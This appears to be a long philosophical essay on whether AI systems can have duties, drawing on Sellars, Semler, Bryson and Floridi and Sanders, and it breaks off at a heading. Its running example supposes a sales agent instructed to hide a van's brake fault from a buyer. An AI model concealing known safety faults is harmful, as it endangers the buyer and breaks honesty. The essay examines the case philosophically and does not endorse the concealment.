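# What an entity needs in order to have duties, and whether AI systems qualify

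## What a duty is and why having one takes capacities

A duty requires an agent to do something, or not to do it, whether or not the agent wants to. Parents have a duty to feed their children, drivers have a duty to stop at red lights, and people who borrow money have a duty to pay it back. An entity that can have duties of its own is a duty-bearer. Ordinary adults are the standard example. Software that negotiates, buys and sells for people is a newer and more doubtful candidate.

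Most of the ethics of AI concerns the duties of people. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about AI systems as objects, meaning tools that humans make and use, from questions about AI systems as subjects, where the ethics is for the systems themselves. The first group includes privacy, bias and opacity. Whether a system can have a duty belongs to the second group, and answering it requires a fairly precise idea of what duties are.

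### Duties to someone

Many duties are directed, meaning that their bearer owes them to a particular party. Breaching a directed duty wrongs that party, who may also demand that the bearer perform it. Someone who sees a swimmer drowning and has a life preserver at hand owes it to the swimmer to throw it. Someone who tramples another person's sand castle for the pleasure of wrecking it does wrong and also wrongs the builder. Both examples come from de Kenessey (2019), who thinks that sorting acts into obligatory, permissible and wrong leaves out who is owed the duty. A general duty to give to charity seems to be owed to no particular party, though some philosophers hold that people owe even that duty to someone.

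Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to one party rather than another. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, discusses three answers. On control theories, a duty is owed to the party who can waive or enforce it; on demand theories, to the party with the standing to insist on it; and on interest theories, to the party whose interests it serves. These theories can give different answers about the same promise. Suppose a woman promises a friend that she will visit his elderly parents. The parents benefit from the visit, but she made the promise to the friend, and he is the one who can release her from it. A simple interest theory has trouble explaining why she owes the duty to him. May finds serious difficulties in all three theories but thinks that none deserves outright dismissal.

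Gilbert (2024), in *Rights and Demands*, treats a duty to a person as the counterpart of that person's standing to demand the act. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, looks instead at what follows a breach, when the party who was owed the duty is the right one to receive an apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. Which account is correct makes little difference among competent adults but more with a machine, since a demand presupposes that its recipient can understand it, and an apology presupposes that whoever gives it can mean it.

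### What a clock ought to do

A clock ought to keep time, but clocks have no duties. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, describes how the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explained this by distinguishing two kinds of rules. Rules of action concern what someone ought to do, such as keep a promise, and an agent satisfies such a rule by acting because of it. Rules of criticism concern how something ought to be, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour." A clock cannot act, but it can run correctly or incorrectly, because its designer, maker and keeper all worked to produce the correct pattern. Falling chalk has no such standard, so nothing would count as the chalk falling wrongly.

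A standard for a thing often creates work for people. O’Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, describes how this goes in language teaching, Sellars's own case. Speakers of English ought to be such that they respond to red apples with thoughts of red apples, and this norm takes effect through rules about what their teachers ought to do. Clocks are similar. If passengers rely on the station clock, the staff must wind it and repair it. That duty is about the clock, but it belongs to the staff. (It also takes more than the standard to create it. Nobody has to mend a broken clock in an attic.)

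The grammar of a sentence does not show who has a duty. In *Williams on ought*, Broome points out that "Alison ought to get a sun hat" and "Alex ought to get a severe punishment" have the same form. Alison's ought belongs to her, or as Broome puts it, she owns it, so she is at fault if she gets no hat. Alex is not at fault if he goes unpunished. If Kevin ought to receive a medal from the king, the ought may well be the king's. "The chatbot ought to give accurate answers" could therefore state a standard for a product, a duty of the company that runs it, or a duty of the chatbot itself. Semler (2025) points out in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean only that it is failing at its function, not that it has committed a moral wrong.

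We also cannot tell who has a duty by seeing who fulfils it. Broome borrows a case in which a manager has an obligation that the company's financial statement reach the board every month. A helpful assistant sends it without asking, which fulfils the manager's obligation even though the manager has done nothing. An AI system that always behaved well might likewise be fulfilling other people's duties and have none of its own.

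### Doing wrong without being to blame

Having a duty, which concerns what someone must do, is also different from being blameworthy for having broken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share for holding a person responsible. The person must have had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, known about the possible consequences and been able to consider them, and chosen freely. A person can still have a duty when one of these conditions isn't met. Semler imagines a man who is coerced into stealing his coworker's dog. It would be reasonable not to blame him, but not to say that he did nothing wrong.

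Semler argues from such cases that there are two levels of moral agency. A "deontic" moral agent can act rightly or wrongly. A "responsible" moral agent can also deserve blame. Children are among her examples of entities that reach only the lower level. A girl who punches a classmate has acted wrongly, though adults do not hold her to account as they would another adult. Semler thinks "wrong" is more than a teaching device here, because people say the same thing to each other when the girl is out of earshot and there is nobody to teach.

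The child supports the two-level view better than the coerced thief does, because she still lacks some of an adult's capacity and seems to do wrong anyway. The thief has all of an adult's capacities, so a critic can say that his act counts as wrong only because he is generally a responsible person, though he has an excuse this time. Semler replies that it would be strange if merely acting wrongly depended on a more sophisticated capacity that the act does not exercise. This reply is fair but not decisive. If Semler is right about the child, then showing that nobody could properly blame an AI system would not be enough to show that the system has no duties.

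Being a moral agent is different from being a moral patient, meaning an entity that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but has no duties. The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, although Semler sees no obvious reason why an agent must also be a patient. Whether people can wrong an AI system is therefore a separate question from whether the system can have duties to them.

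### The argument from guidance

One argument that having a duty takes capacities starts from what duties are for. A duty is a requirement on conduct, and its point is to guide its bearer. On Sellars's account, an agent satisfies a rule of action by acting because of the rule, not just in line with it. To do that, the agent must be able to register that the requirement exists, recognise a situation in which it applies, and change course if need be. A requirement cannot guide something that can do none of this, such as a clock. People can repair such a thing, fence it in or switch it off, but addressing a requirement to it would serve no purpose, so it cannot have duties.

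Semler makes a related argument from fairness. It would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they lack the moral concepts to understand the demand. This is persuasive about people but less so about machines, because demanding the impossible of a machine is not unfair to it if it cannot be wronged. The argument from guidance avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone being wronged.

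People who ignore their duties still have them. A nurse who falls asleep for an hour on a night shift cannot respond to anything, but still has a duty to watch the patients. A cheat who does not care about honesty still has a duty to be honest. The argument must therefore be about capacities that an entity keeps even when it fails or refuses to use them.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams presents a harder case. In an early paper, as Broome reads it, Williams held that a person morally ought to do certain things even if moral considerations cannot motivate her because she stands outside the whole system of beliefs behind them. Such an ought seems unable to guide her. But on the reading that Williams himself later gave and Broome defends, the same paper denied that any ought belongs to a person, and an ought that belongs to nobody is closer to the clock's standard than to a duty. Williams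 later changed his mind and accepted that some oughts do belong to people. His example was the thought that everyone must refrain from lying, which concerns what each person must do rather than a general project of there being no lies. The outsider in the early paper also presumably understands what others ask of her but lacks a motive to do it.

Some consequentialists will reject this whole approach because they think only outcomes matter, not what kind of thing produced them. Semler replies that a patch of ice would then be a moral agent whenever a pedestrian slipped on it. She admits that a staunch consequentialist may accept this or decide that moral agency was never important.

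The argument's main limit is that it does not say how much capacity is enough. A thermostat fails even on a lenient reading of "taking up" a requirement, because it responds to the temperature and not to any requirement that the room be warm. Software that stores an instruction, detects when it applies and adjusts its output is much harder to classify. Most of the disagreement about AI systems is over what counts as taking up a requirement.

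### An adult, a toddler and a dog

A competent adult who has borrowed a friend's bicycle until Sunday clearly has a duty to return it by then, and this requirement guides her throughout. She knows what she agreed to. When Sunday comes, she notices and takes the bicycle back, even though she would like to keep it. If the friend calls on Friday because his car has broken down, she understands that he may need the bicycle back early. If she forgets to return it, she can explain herself and apologise.

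Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would refuse if refusing brought him more playtime. The toddler acts, has goals, and behaves as the norm requires, but he isn't motivated by the norm. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, a second work from the same year, Semler (2025) concludes that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. A parent who tells the toddler "you ought to share" is helping him become someone who can have that duty, but for now the duties are mostly the parent's.

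A dog that has learned through treats and scolding to stay off the sofa shows what Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour. The pattern exists because someone selectively reinforced it, not because anyone, including the dog, acts with the intention of producing it. Dogs can still be subject to standards, as a guide dog ought to stop at the kerb. But when a dog bites the postman, the owner who left the gate open may have broken a duty, while the dog has not if it is like the lion Semler describes. The lion's killing of its prey is an action, but the notion of wrongness means nothing to the lion. Semler notes that some scholars credit some animals with moral concepts. If they are right, those animals have a claim to the lower level of moral agency.

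Being trained by reinforcement does not in itself disqualify the dog from having duties. On Sellars's account, people learn much of their language the same way, and mature speakers still come to grasp rules of action. Whether a learner qualifies depends on what the training produced, and this applies equally to AI systems, which developers also shape by reinforcement.

### Several meanings of "moral agent"

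Much of the literature asks whether AI systems are moral agents, which may be a different question from whether they can have duties. Semler compares two standard definitions of moral agents. Vinit Haksar defines them as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality. He adds that they are accountable, have moral duties, and are open to praise and blame, but does not say whether an entity needs all of these or only some. Gary Watson defines them as those who can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters. He adds autonomy and accountability (being answerable to others), but leaves open whether these are part of moral agency or only help a person to be competent.

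Semler lists eight ideas that share one name: facing moral expectations, having obligations, being accountable, being open to praise and blame, having moral worth, acting competently, being autonomous, and being answerable. At least some of these can be present without others. The girl who punched her classmate has obligations but not an adult's accountability. A program that reliably gave sound moral advice would be competent in a sense, but it would not follow that it had any obligation to give that advice. It might fit the opening words of Watson's definition but fail Haksar's.

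Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This is a demanding standard, and if children can act wrongly before they meet it, an entity may need less than this to have duties. A system that is not a moral agent in this full sense may therefore still have duties.

### A van for sale

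Among AI systems, language-model agents raise the question most sharply. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it plan, remember, use tools and act over many steps. With access to an email account and a sales site, the agent can advertise an item, answer questions about it, haggle and arrange the handover without anyone reading its messages before they are sent.

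Imagine that an AI agent is selling a used van for the van's owner. On Tuesday it writes to a buyer that it will hold the van for her until Friday. On Wednesday she asks whether the brakes are sound. The brakes have a fault, which is recorded in the agent's notes, but the owner has told the agent not to mention it. A consumer law covering the sale requires disclosure of known safety faults. The case raises three possible duties: to keep the promise, not to deceive, and to obey the law.

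If the agent has a duty to keep the promise, it owes that duty to the buyer. She can insist that the van stay off the market until Friday or release the agent from the promise, but the owner cannot release the agent on her behalf. The agent would also owe her the duty not to deceive. The legal duty comes from the state, which may enforce it even if the buyer never complains.

The owner plausibly has duties about all three matters, and the agent, as a product, ought to give accurate answers just as a clock ought to keep time. The dispute is over whether the agent itself owes the buyer anything. Its conduct alone will not settle this, because if it tells her about the brakes, it may be fulfilling a duty of its own, or it may be like the assistant who sent in the manager's financial statement. Calling Tuesday's message a promise already assumes that the agent can owe her something. Semler makes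 the point with a giraffe that somebody has put in charge of security at a bank. If the giraffe takes the money, it has not stolen it, because stealing is a moral concept that giraffes lack, and the wrongdoer is the manager who gave it the job.

Deciding what the van agent can owe means working through seven questions, and the order saves effort.

1. Does being a made and owned thing rule out having duties? If it does, the agent's abilities are beside the point and only the duties of people remain.
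2. Is the system an agent, or does it merely produce outputs? Something that never acts cannot act because of a requirement.
3. Does it respond to reasons? Its answer about the brakes should differ if the fault is a worn pedal cover, or if the buyer plans to drive children over a mountain pass.
4. Does it understand norms? A system might react to the right features of a case without grasping what holding a van for someone involves, for example when a second buyer offers more money on Thursday.
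5. Can it answer for what it does? The buyer may later ask why it kept quiet about the brakes. Giving her its actual reason requires that it had one, which is why this comes after the questions about reasons and norms.
6. Must it be conscious? Those who say yes often argue that one of the earlier capacities is impossible without consciousness, so it helps to have the capacities clear beforehand.
7. May the law impose duties on it anyway? Legislators already bind corporations, and a system that failed every moral test might still be something that a statute could usefully address.

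## Deciding whether being a made and owned tool rules duties out

On the instrument view, AI systems are tools, and every duty concerning their behaviour falls on the people who make, own or use them. When someone breaks a window with a hammer, the hammer's abilities are irrelevant to who is responsible. If the van agent is a tool in the same sense, its abilities don't affect who owes the buyer what, and nobody needs to answer the other six questions.

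### Bryson's argument

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, is the best-known defence of this view. She defines a robot as any artificial entity that turns perception into action in the real world, which includes the van agent and any digital assistant that listens and talks.

Her first premise is that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, which exist only because people decided to make them. Her second premise is that people determine what robots want and do, whether they write the behaviour in directly, specify the robot's intelligence, or specify only how the robot acquires its intelligence. Learning puts more steps between the maker and the behaviour, but the process still starts with a human decision. A robot will be frustrated by failing at a goal only if somebody programs it to be.

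The third premise is that treating robots as persons does damage. People have limited time, money and attention, and they cannot give each other what they give a robot. Treating robots as persons also misplaces responsibility. Bryson compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused prisoners, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. Her other example is an unstaffed railway station. If a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages but has also lowered the service it is responsible for, from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do.

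Bryson concludes that robots should bear no moral or legal responsibility, and that builders have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. For instance, builders should back up a robot's memories elsewhere so that no one ever hesitates between saving a robot and saving a human from a fire. Much of this concerns what people owe robots. Bryson uses "moral agency" here to mean being owed obligations, which most philosophers would call moral patiency. A reader could accept Bryson's view of what people owe robots and still wonder whether a robot could owe something to a person.

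By "slaves" Bryson meant servants that people own. She assumed that no human may be a slave and expected the word to mark robots as not human. Many readers thought she meant that people could build humanlike robots and treat them badly. She says in Eric Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising* that she regrets the title. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) writes that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history, and that she has dropped the line from her talks. She agrees there that no one should own a moral subject. Since manufacturers will own whatever they make, she thinks they should not make moral subjects.

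Bryson has also changed her argument. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), she holds that societies must decide AI's place in morality rather than discover it, because they design both the machines and the moral rules. She defines a moral action as one where the agent has more than one option, its society regards at least one option as better than the others, and the agent can recognise which one that is and act on this information. A trained pet can meet these conditions, and Bryson has no doubt that people can program or train machines to recognise acceptable actions and choose accordingly.

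Bryson does not call such choices the machine's own. She thinks that would make sense only if its makers had obscured its decision process so much that people could influence it only through sanctions. Ordinary machine learning does not obscure the process that much, because developers understand the basic principles of optimisation. This part of her argument looks weaker for large language models, whose developers understand optimisation but often cannot predict what a model will tell a particular buyer. Her conclusion does not depend on it, though. She accepts that AI systems that meet the requirements for moral agency may be technically possible, but argues that people can and should avoid making them. In 2016 she called the "should" open to debate, and she still defended it in the journal version of *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018).

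### Two claims in one view

The instrument view therefore contains two claims, first that artifacts cannot have duties, and second that people should not build artifacts that have duties or describe artifacts as having them. The second could be true even if the first is false, just as a country may have good reasons not to let fourteen-year-olds sign loan agreements even though some of them understand the terms. By 2016 Bryson was defending the second claim and had largely given up the first.

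Her recent work seems to lean back towards the first claim, but on new grounds. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) concede that AI systems are no longer simply tools, because they are general-purpose and can carry out chains of actions without a person prompting each one. They still think that only humans should count as moral agents, because accountability works through penalties that people reliably want to avoid, such as losing a job or spending years in prison. Developers can design a digital system to respond to penalties, but developers, operators or intruders can remove that response just as easily.

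Whatever its merits, this argument depends mainly on the claim that nothing the systems care about is secure against editing, and ownership plays little part in it. People have to examine the systems to know whether the claim is true and how much it matters.

### Property with duties

Ownership cannot establish that an entity has no duties, because people have owned other people who had duties. Enslaved people in Rome were property, but *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) describes a Roman legal device, the *peculium*, that let a slave without legal personality do more than act as his master's agent. Slave codes in the American South made people property and also punished them for theft, violence and running away. In *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), James Madison set out the Southern case for counting slaves partly as persons. Part of that case was that the law treated slaves as moral persons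 by punishing them for violence against others.

Punishment alone is weak evidence that those punished have duties, since medieval courts also tried animals. And many of the duties that slave law imposed, above all the duty to obey the master, were unjust and plausibly had no moral force. But enslaved people also had ordinary moral duties. An enslaved woman who promised to look after a neighbour's child owed it to the neighbour to do so, whoever legally owned her. Véliz, an opponent of machine moral agency, similarly notes in *Moral zombies* (2021) that slaves can be morally responsible agents even though others violate their right to run their own lives.

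Bryson could reply that enslaved people were persons whom others wrongly owned, while robots are not persons. That is true, but it makes the difference depend on what enslaved people were and what they could do, rather than on ownership. The example also does not imply that AI systems resemble enslaved people, and Chesterman warns that equating the two risks trivialising what the struggle for human rights achieved. The comparison is useful only for rebutting the inference that an entity has no duties because somebody owns it.

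People owned slaves but had not designed them, whereas a company is both made and owned. The law still holds a company to its contracts, so being made and owned does not rule out legal duties. But a company decides and acts through people, who supply the understanding needed to keep a contract. The example therefore leaves open whether a made thing could have duties without people to supply that understanding.

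### Objections to the slave model

Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, objects in Molinsky's episode that people who treat a thing as a slave will develop the habits of slaveholders, whether or not the thing is conscious. He is also uncomfortable with the reassurance that robots are only machines, because defenders of slavery similarly said that slaves were neither human nor intelligent, while depending on their humanity every day. The comparison with slavery also appeared in a 1950s advert, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), which promised that slavery would be back by 1965, this time with robots.

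Molinsky replies to Hampton that robots really are not human. Bryson would add that the danger comes mostly from making robots look and act like people, which she opposes. Formosa and Ryan take a middle position in *Making Moral Machines*, arguing that people have an indirect reason not to mistreat a humanoid robot with advanced social skills, because doing so could encourage them to mistreat each other. That reason hardly applies to a robotic vacuum cleaner. Hampton's objection is a good reason to drop the word "slave" and to be wary of humanlike servants, but it does not show that robots have duties to anyone.

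Formosa and Ryan cite David Gunkel, a philosopher who has long argued with Bryson about these questions, for the view that AI systems which make some decisions on their own are not mere instruments. On this view, developers and owners are not fully responsible for what their systems do, which leaves a "responsibility gap", meaning a harm for which nobody is fully responsible. Bryson replies that designers must still watch for surprising behaviour. If a man's dog or car kills a child, the law may hold him responsible for negligence or manslaughter, though not murder. A responsibility gap also would not show that the machine had a duty, just as the patch of ice in Semler's example has no duty when a pedestrian slips on it.

 

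A third objection, which Formosa and Ryan trace to Ryan Tonkens, is that people should not create artificial moral agents because enslaving a moral agent would be wrong. Formosa and Ryan reply that enslaving a baby would also be wrong, but this is no reason not to have children. They also point out that most useful machines need no moral capacities, so people could keep using simple robots as they do now.

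### Values that somebody else chose

The argument from design is a stronger reason to think that artifacts cannot have duties. If a system's makers chose its values, then what it does seems to be their doing. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) quotes a version from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, no matter how independently they come to behave.

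The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. Behdadi and Munthe quote Thomas Powers, who compares a child's DNA to software and hardware, and childhood lessons to outside instructions. If outside shaping alone ruled out moral agency, no human would be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders add that software often has no single author whose intentions it carries out. Teams write it, partly from components whose origin nobody has checked, and it may then adapt or interact with other software in ways no one foresaw.

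Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, think this reply misses the point because the kind of shaping matters. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values. They then borrow a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are alike in every relevant respect, autonomy must depend partly on a person's history.

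Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to destroy. Mele covers this with a second case, in which a devil creates an agent whose values are in place from the start. Some of them are "unsheddable", meaning that her psychology prevents her from doing anything that would let her give them up. Mele regards such values as compelled, unless the agent arranged the compulsion herself. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even robots that learn are in this position. To start learning, a robot needs an objective, such as a reward function that scores its behaviour. Engineers supply the objective, the robot cannot shed it, and everything the robot learns builds on it. They defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

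One problem with Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is that it may still apply to people. They say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so natural selection could be a source. Babies want comfort and dislike pain before they have any control over their mental lives, and most adults could not shed these attitudes if they tried. If some attitudes that people cannot shed do not rule out duties, then what matters is which values an agent cannot shed and how much room they leave for choice, and both vary between systems.

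Programming, training and upbringing do differ in how much room they leave for departing from what was instilled. A programmer who writes "never mention faults" has decided what the program will do with every future customer. Developers who train a language model reward some answers over others and get general dispositions, which may carry over to cases they never considered. The deployed model runs on the result of that training, so it is an open question whether an argument in conversation can move it away from a trained preference. Parents also reward and punish, but a child has wants of her own, argues back, and may reject her parents' values at twenty. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a similar case, in which a soldier's son becomes a mercenary, then comes to doubt his values and ends up a peace activist. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model that disappoints them, which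 parents cannot do with a child, so training is more like Beth's brainwashing than upbringing is.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose another historical test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are responsible for acts produced by a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is their own. People make the mechanism their own by coming to see themselves, on suitable evidence, as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of praise and blame. Children usually acquire this view gradually, as adults hold them to account. A system whose developers simply trained it to call itself accountable would fail the test. Being designed makes the test harder to pass, but a system might still pass if it formed the belief by observing the effects of its own choices and how people responded to them.

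These cases concern responsibility, and an agent may need less to have duties than to be responsible. After the brainwashing, Beth still has to mark her students' essays fairly and turn up to a lunch she has promised a friend. If she misses the lunch because of her new passion for work, the friend may blame the dean, but she still owed it to him to come. Similarly, if the devil's creation has all the capacities of an ordinary adult and borrows a bicycle on her first day, it is hard to see why she would not have to return it. Manipulation may excuse an agent without cancelling her duties, just as Semler's coerced thief does wrong without deserving blame.

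Design can still rule out a particular duty by removing the capacity that the duty needs. If the devil made an agent who could not even consider returning what she borrows, a requirement to return a borrowed bicycle could not guide her. The same would be true if a blow to the head had caused the incapacity, so she lacks the duty because she lacks the capacity, not because somebody designed her.

### Who takes the blame

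The case against building machines to have duties, or describing them as having duties, rests mostly on a worry about blame. Véliz, who also holds that moral agents must be sentient, warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design, commission and audit them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. One of her examples is software that finds customers for American for-profit colleges by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. The degrees are expensive and do little for graduates in the job market. Punishing the software would be only for show, and the people who decided to recruit this way could carry on.

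The legal version of the worry is about money. Chesterman points out that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the harm it caused, even though the car might own nothing. Air Canada tried a related defence over its website chatbot and lost. British researchers had tried to prevent such arguments in 2011 with a set of principles for robotics, which Bryson helped to write. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is with a car.

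However, giving one party a duty need not take any away from another. In Bryson's own example, she allows that some of the privates at Abu Ghraib may have been culpable, but still places ultimate responsibility with the chain of command. The soldiers had a duty not to abuse prisoners, their commanders had a duty to prevent it, and neither duty reduced the other. Formosa and Ryan draw on the philosopher Sven Nyholm's idea of "responsibility networks", in which several parties each bear some responsibility. A dog owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. For driverless cars, they mention a proposal to make all users pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the risks the cars impose on others. They admit that this may not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

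Despite this reply, Véliz's worry remains plausible as a prediction about how people behave. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. A customer who hears that "the system broke its duty" may well stop looking for the manager. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when blaming the wrong entity hides the fact that nobody has taken responsibility. They argue that ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. An office can keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that the staff who use an AI system can check whether it is working correctly.

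Those safeguards would be just as useful if the system had duties. The worry about blame therefore supports a fairly strict rule that nobody may cite a machine's duty as a reason to do less themselves. It is also a good reason not to build machines that invite people to blame them. But it cannot show that a machine has no duties, because people could misuse the claim that it has them even if the claim were true.

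### Allocating responsibility

Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of what artificial entities are with the question of how, and to what extent, people should include them in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible. They think the debate has stalled between a standard conception of moral agency, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and a functionalist conception, which requires only certain kinds of behaviour. The two sides often mean different things by the same words, and neither conception settles what a hospital or an army should do. They suggest that people could discuss all of this without using the term "moral agent".

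This approach has practical advantages. A hospital that installs a triage system can decide today who checks its recommendations and who compensates a patient if the system makes a mistake, without first settling a dispute about free will. Véliz finds the approach unsatisfying. She says people ask whether AI systems are moral agents because the answer has practical consequences. If the systems are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do.

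Véliz is right that the old question remains, though in a narrower form. A hospital could assign the triage system a duty to warn nurses about uncertain cases, but this would achieve nothing if the system could not tell which cases were uncertain. Behdadi and Munthe themselves acknowledge that if the social value of blaming something were enough to make it responsible, people might have to start blaming infants whenever that was useful. A sensible allocation of duties has to consider what each party can do. Their proposal is therefore a good way to assign human duties now, but someone must still examine the machine before assigning a duty to it.

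### The van again

The van's owner may not own the agent. He may pay a monthly fee to a company that trained the underlying model and runs the agent on its own computers. If ownership decided whether the agent could owe the buyer anything, somebody would have to read the contract to find out. That would be absurd, because her claim to have the van held until Friday does not depend on who owns the software.

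The company's training matters more, because the owner has told the agent to keep quiet about the brakes. If training has left the agent able only to obey, a duty to tell the buyer cannot guide it, and only the people involved can have that duty. If the agent can weigh the instruction against the buyer's safety and refuse, it may still have a duty to her, even though the company gave it its concern for safety. Whether it can do this depends on the particular system.

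The human duties are clear in the meantime. The owner must disclose the fault, and the company should make it hard for customers to use its agent to hide safety problems. The buyer also needs a way to find out who the owner and the company are. If she drives away with bad brakes, neither can answer her complaint by saying that the agent should have told her about them.

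## Checking whether a system is an agent

To hold a van until Friday, a seller has to turn other buyers away, which is an action. Only an agent can act, so only an agent can have a duty to act or to refrain from acting. A landslide is not an agent, so it violates no duty when it blocks a road. If the van agent's messages are only outputs and not actions, the owner and the company may have wronged the buyer, but the agent cannot have.

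Philosophers' standards for agency vary widely. An email filter can meet the least demanding standard, but philosophers who defend the most demanding one say that no current AI system meets it.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give the least demanding test for agency. They want to identify agents without settling what goes on in anyone's mind, since observers cannot check that from outside. Every description of a thing includes some features and leaves out others. They call a particular choice of features a "level of abstraction", defined as a finite, non-empty set of observables, each with a definite range of possible values. In their example, three people are discussing the same object, probably a car, and each has a different model of it. A collector notes that it has had one owner, a hobby mechanic that the engine is not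 the original, and an economist that it uses too much fuel.

A thing counts as an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside trigger. It is adaptive if its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to the next, so that it appears to learn from experience.

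Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss he removed the beads for the moves Menace had made, and after a win he added more of them, until Menace stopped losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament, rather than a single game, can see Menace learn, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who also looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At that level Menace is not adaptive, so it is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this result because they think a thing is an agent only relative to a level of description. They regard the users' level as the appropriate one for commercial software,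 because most users cannot read its code.

On this account, a moral agent is an agent that can cause moral good or evil. To judge whether it is good or evil, people choose a quantity they can calculate from the observables and set a limit on it, which Floridi and Sanders call the tolerance. The agent is good if the quantity never exceeds the limit, and evil if it does. For an email filter, the quantity might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

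Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in an unusual sense. They call an agent accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome, even if no one is entitled to blame it. Responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate, also requires the right mental states. Oedipus was accountable in their sense for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid doing it. A rescue dog that finds a buried hiker is also accountable, as a source of good, even though the search is a game to the dog.

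They also propose forms of censure that match the ones people use on each other. Engineers can monitor a bad program and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus software already offers to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file.

### A pump with a dose limit

Imagine a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller. It uses its own clock to start a dose every hour, and before each dose it asks the patient to rate the pain from 0 to 10. The first dose is 2 mg. After any rating above 5, the program makes the next dose 0.5 mg larger. The patient answers 7 every time, so the doses at ten, eleven, midnight and one o'clock are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 mg. The hospital allows at most 4 mg in a single dose and at most 10 mg in any four hours.

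| Observer | What the observer records | Is the pump an agent? | Moral verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | One rating and one dose | No, it shows no sign of learning | None |
| Nurse | Every rating and dose that night | Yes, the same rating leads to larger doses | Good, since no dose exceeds 4 mg |
| Pharmacist | The same, plus the four-hour total | Yes | Evil, since the total is 11 mg |
| Engineer | All of this, plus the program's code | No, the rule for changing the dose stays the same | None |

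Floridi and Sanders argue that stating a level is not enough to justify using it, because some levels are more informative or suit a purpose better. This resolves the disagreement between the nurse and the pharmacist. Too much painkiller over four hours can stop a patient's breathing, so anyone who cares about the patient should use the four-hour total.

The disagreement between the nurse and the engineer is more serious. The engineer has more information than anyone else, and at her level the pump is not an agent. If the nurse learned to read the code, the pump would stop being an agent for her too, even though the pump had not changed. But a patient's claim against the pump, if there were one, could hardly depend on whether the nurse can read code.

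In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) base their objection on this difference between the user's view and the designer's. They picture a program as running on a table of instructions. If the program cannot modify the table, they argue, it is not a moral agent from the designer's view, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Even if a program could rewrite its whole table and learn, they argue, its designer would still have a strong responsibility for what it did.

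Their first claim fits the pump well, since its designer wrote the rule that led to the overdose. But the designer's view cannot always be decisive. A scientist who could record the complete state of a person's brain might also find fixed rules underneath everything the person learns, and that would not show that the person never acts. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) argues more generally that there are no natural levels of abstraction and that the one Floridi and Sanders use for morality is too artificial and simple. The pump example supports this criticism, because the method produces a verdict only after somebody has decided what to look at.

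### Doing harm and owing something

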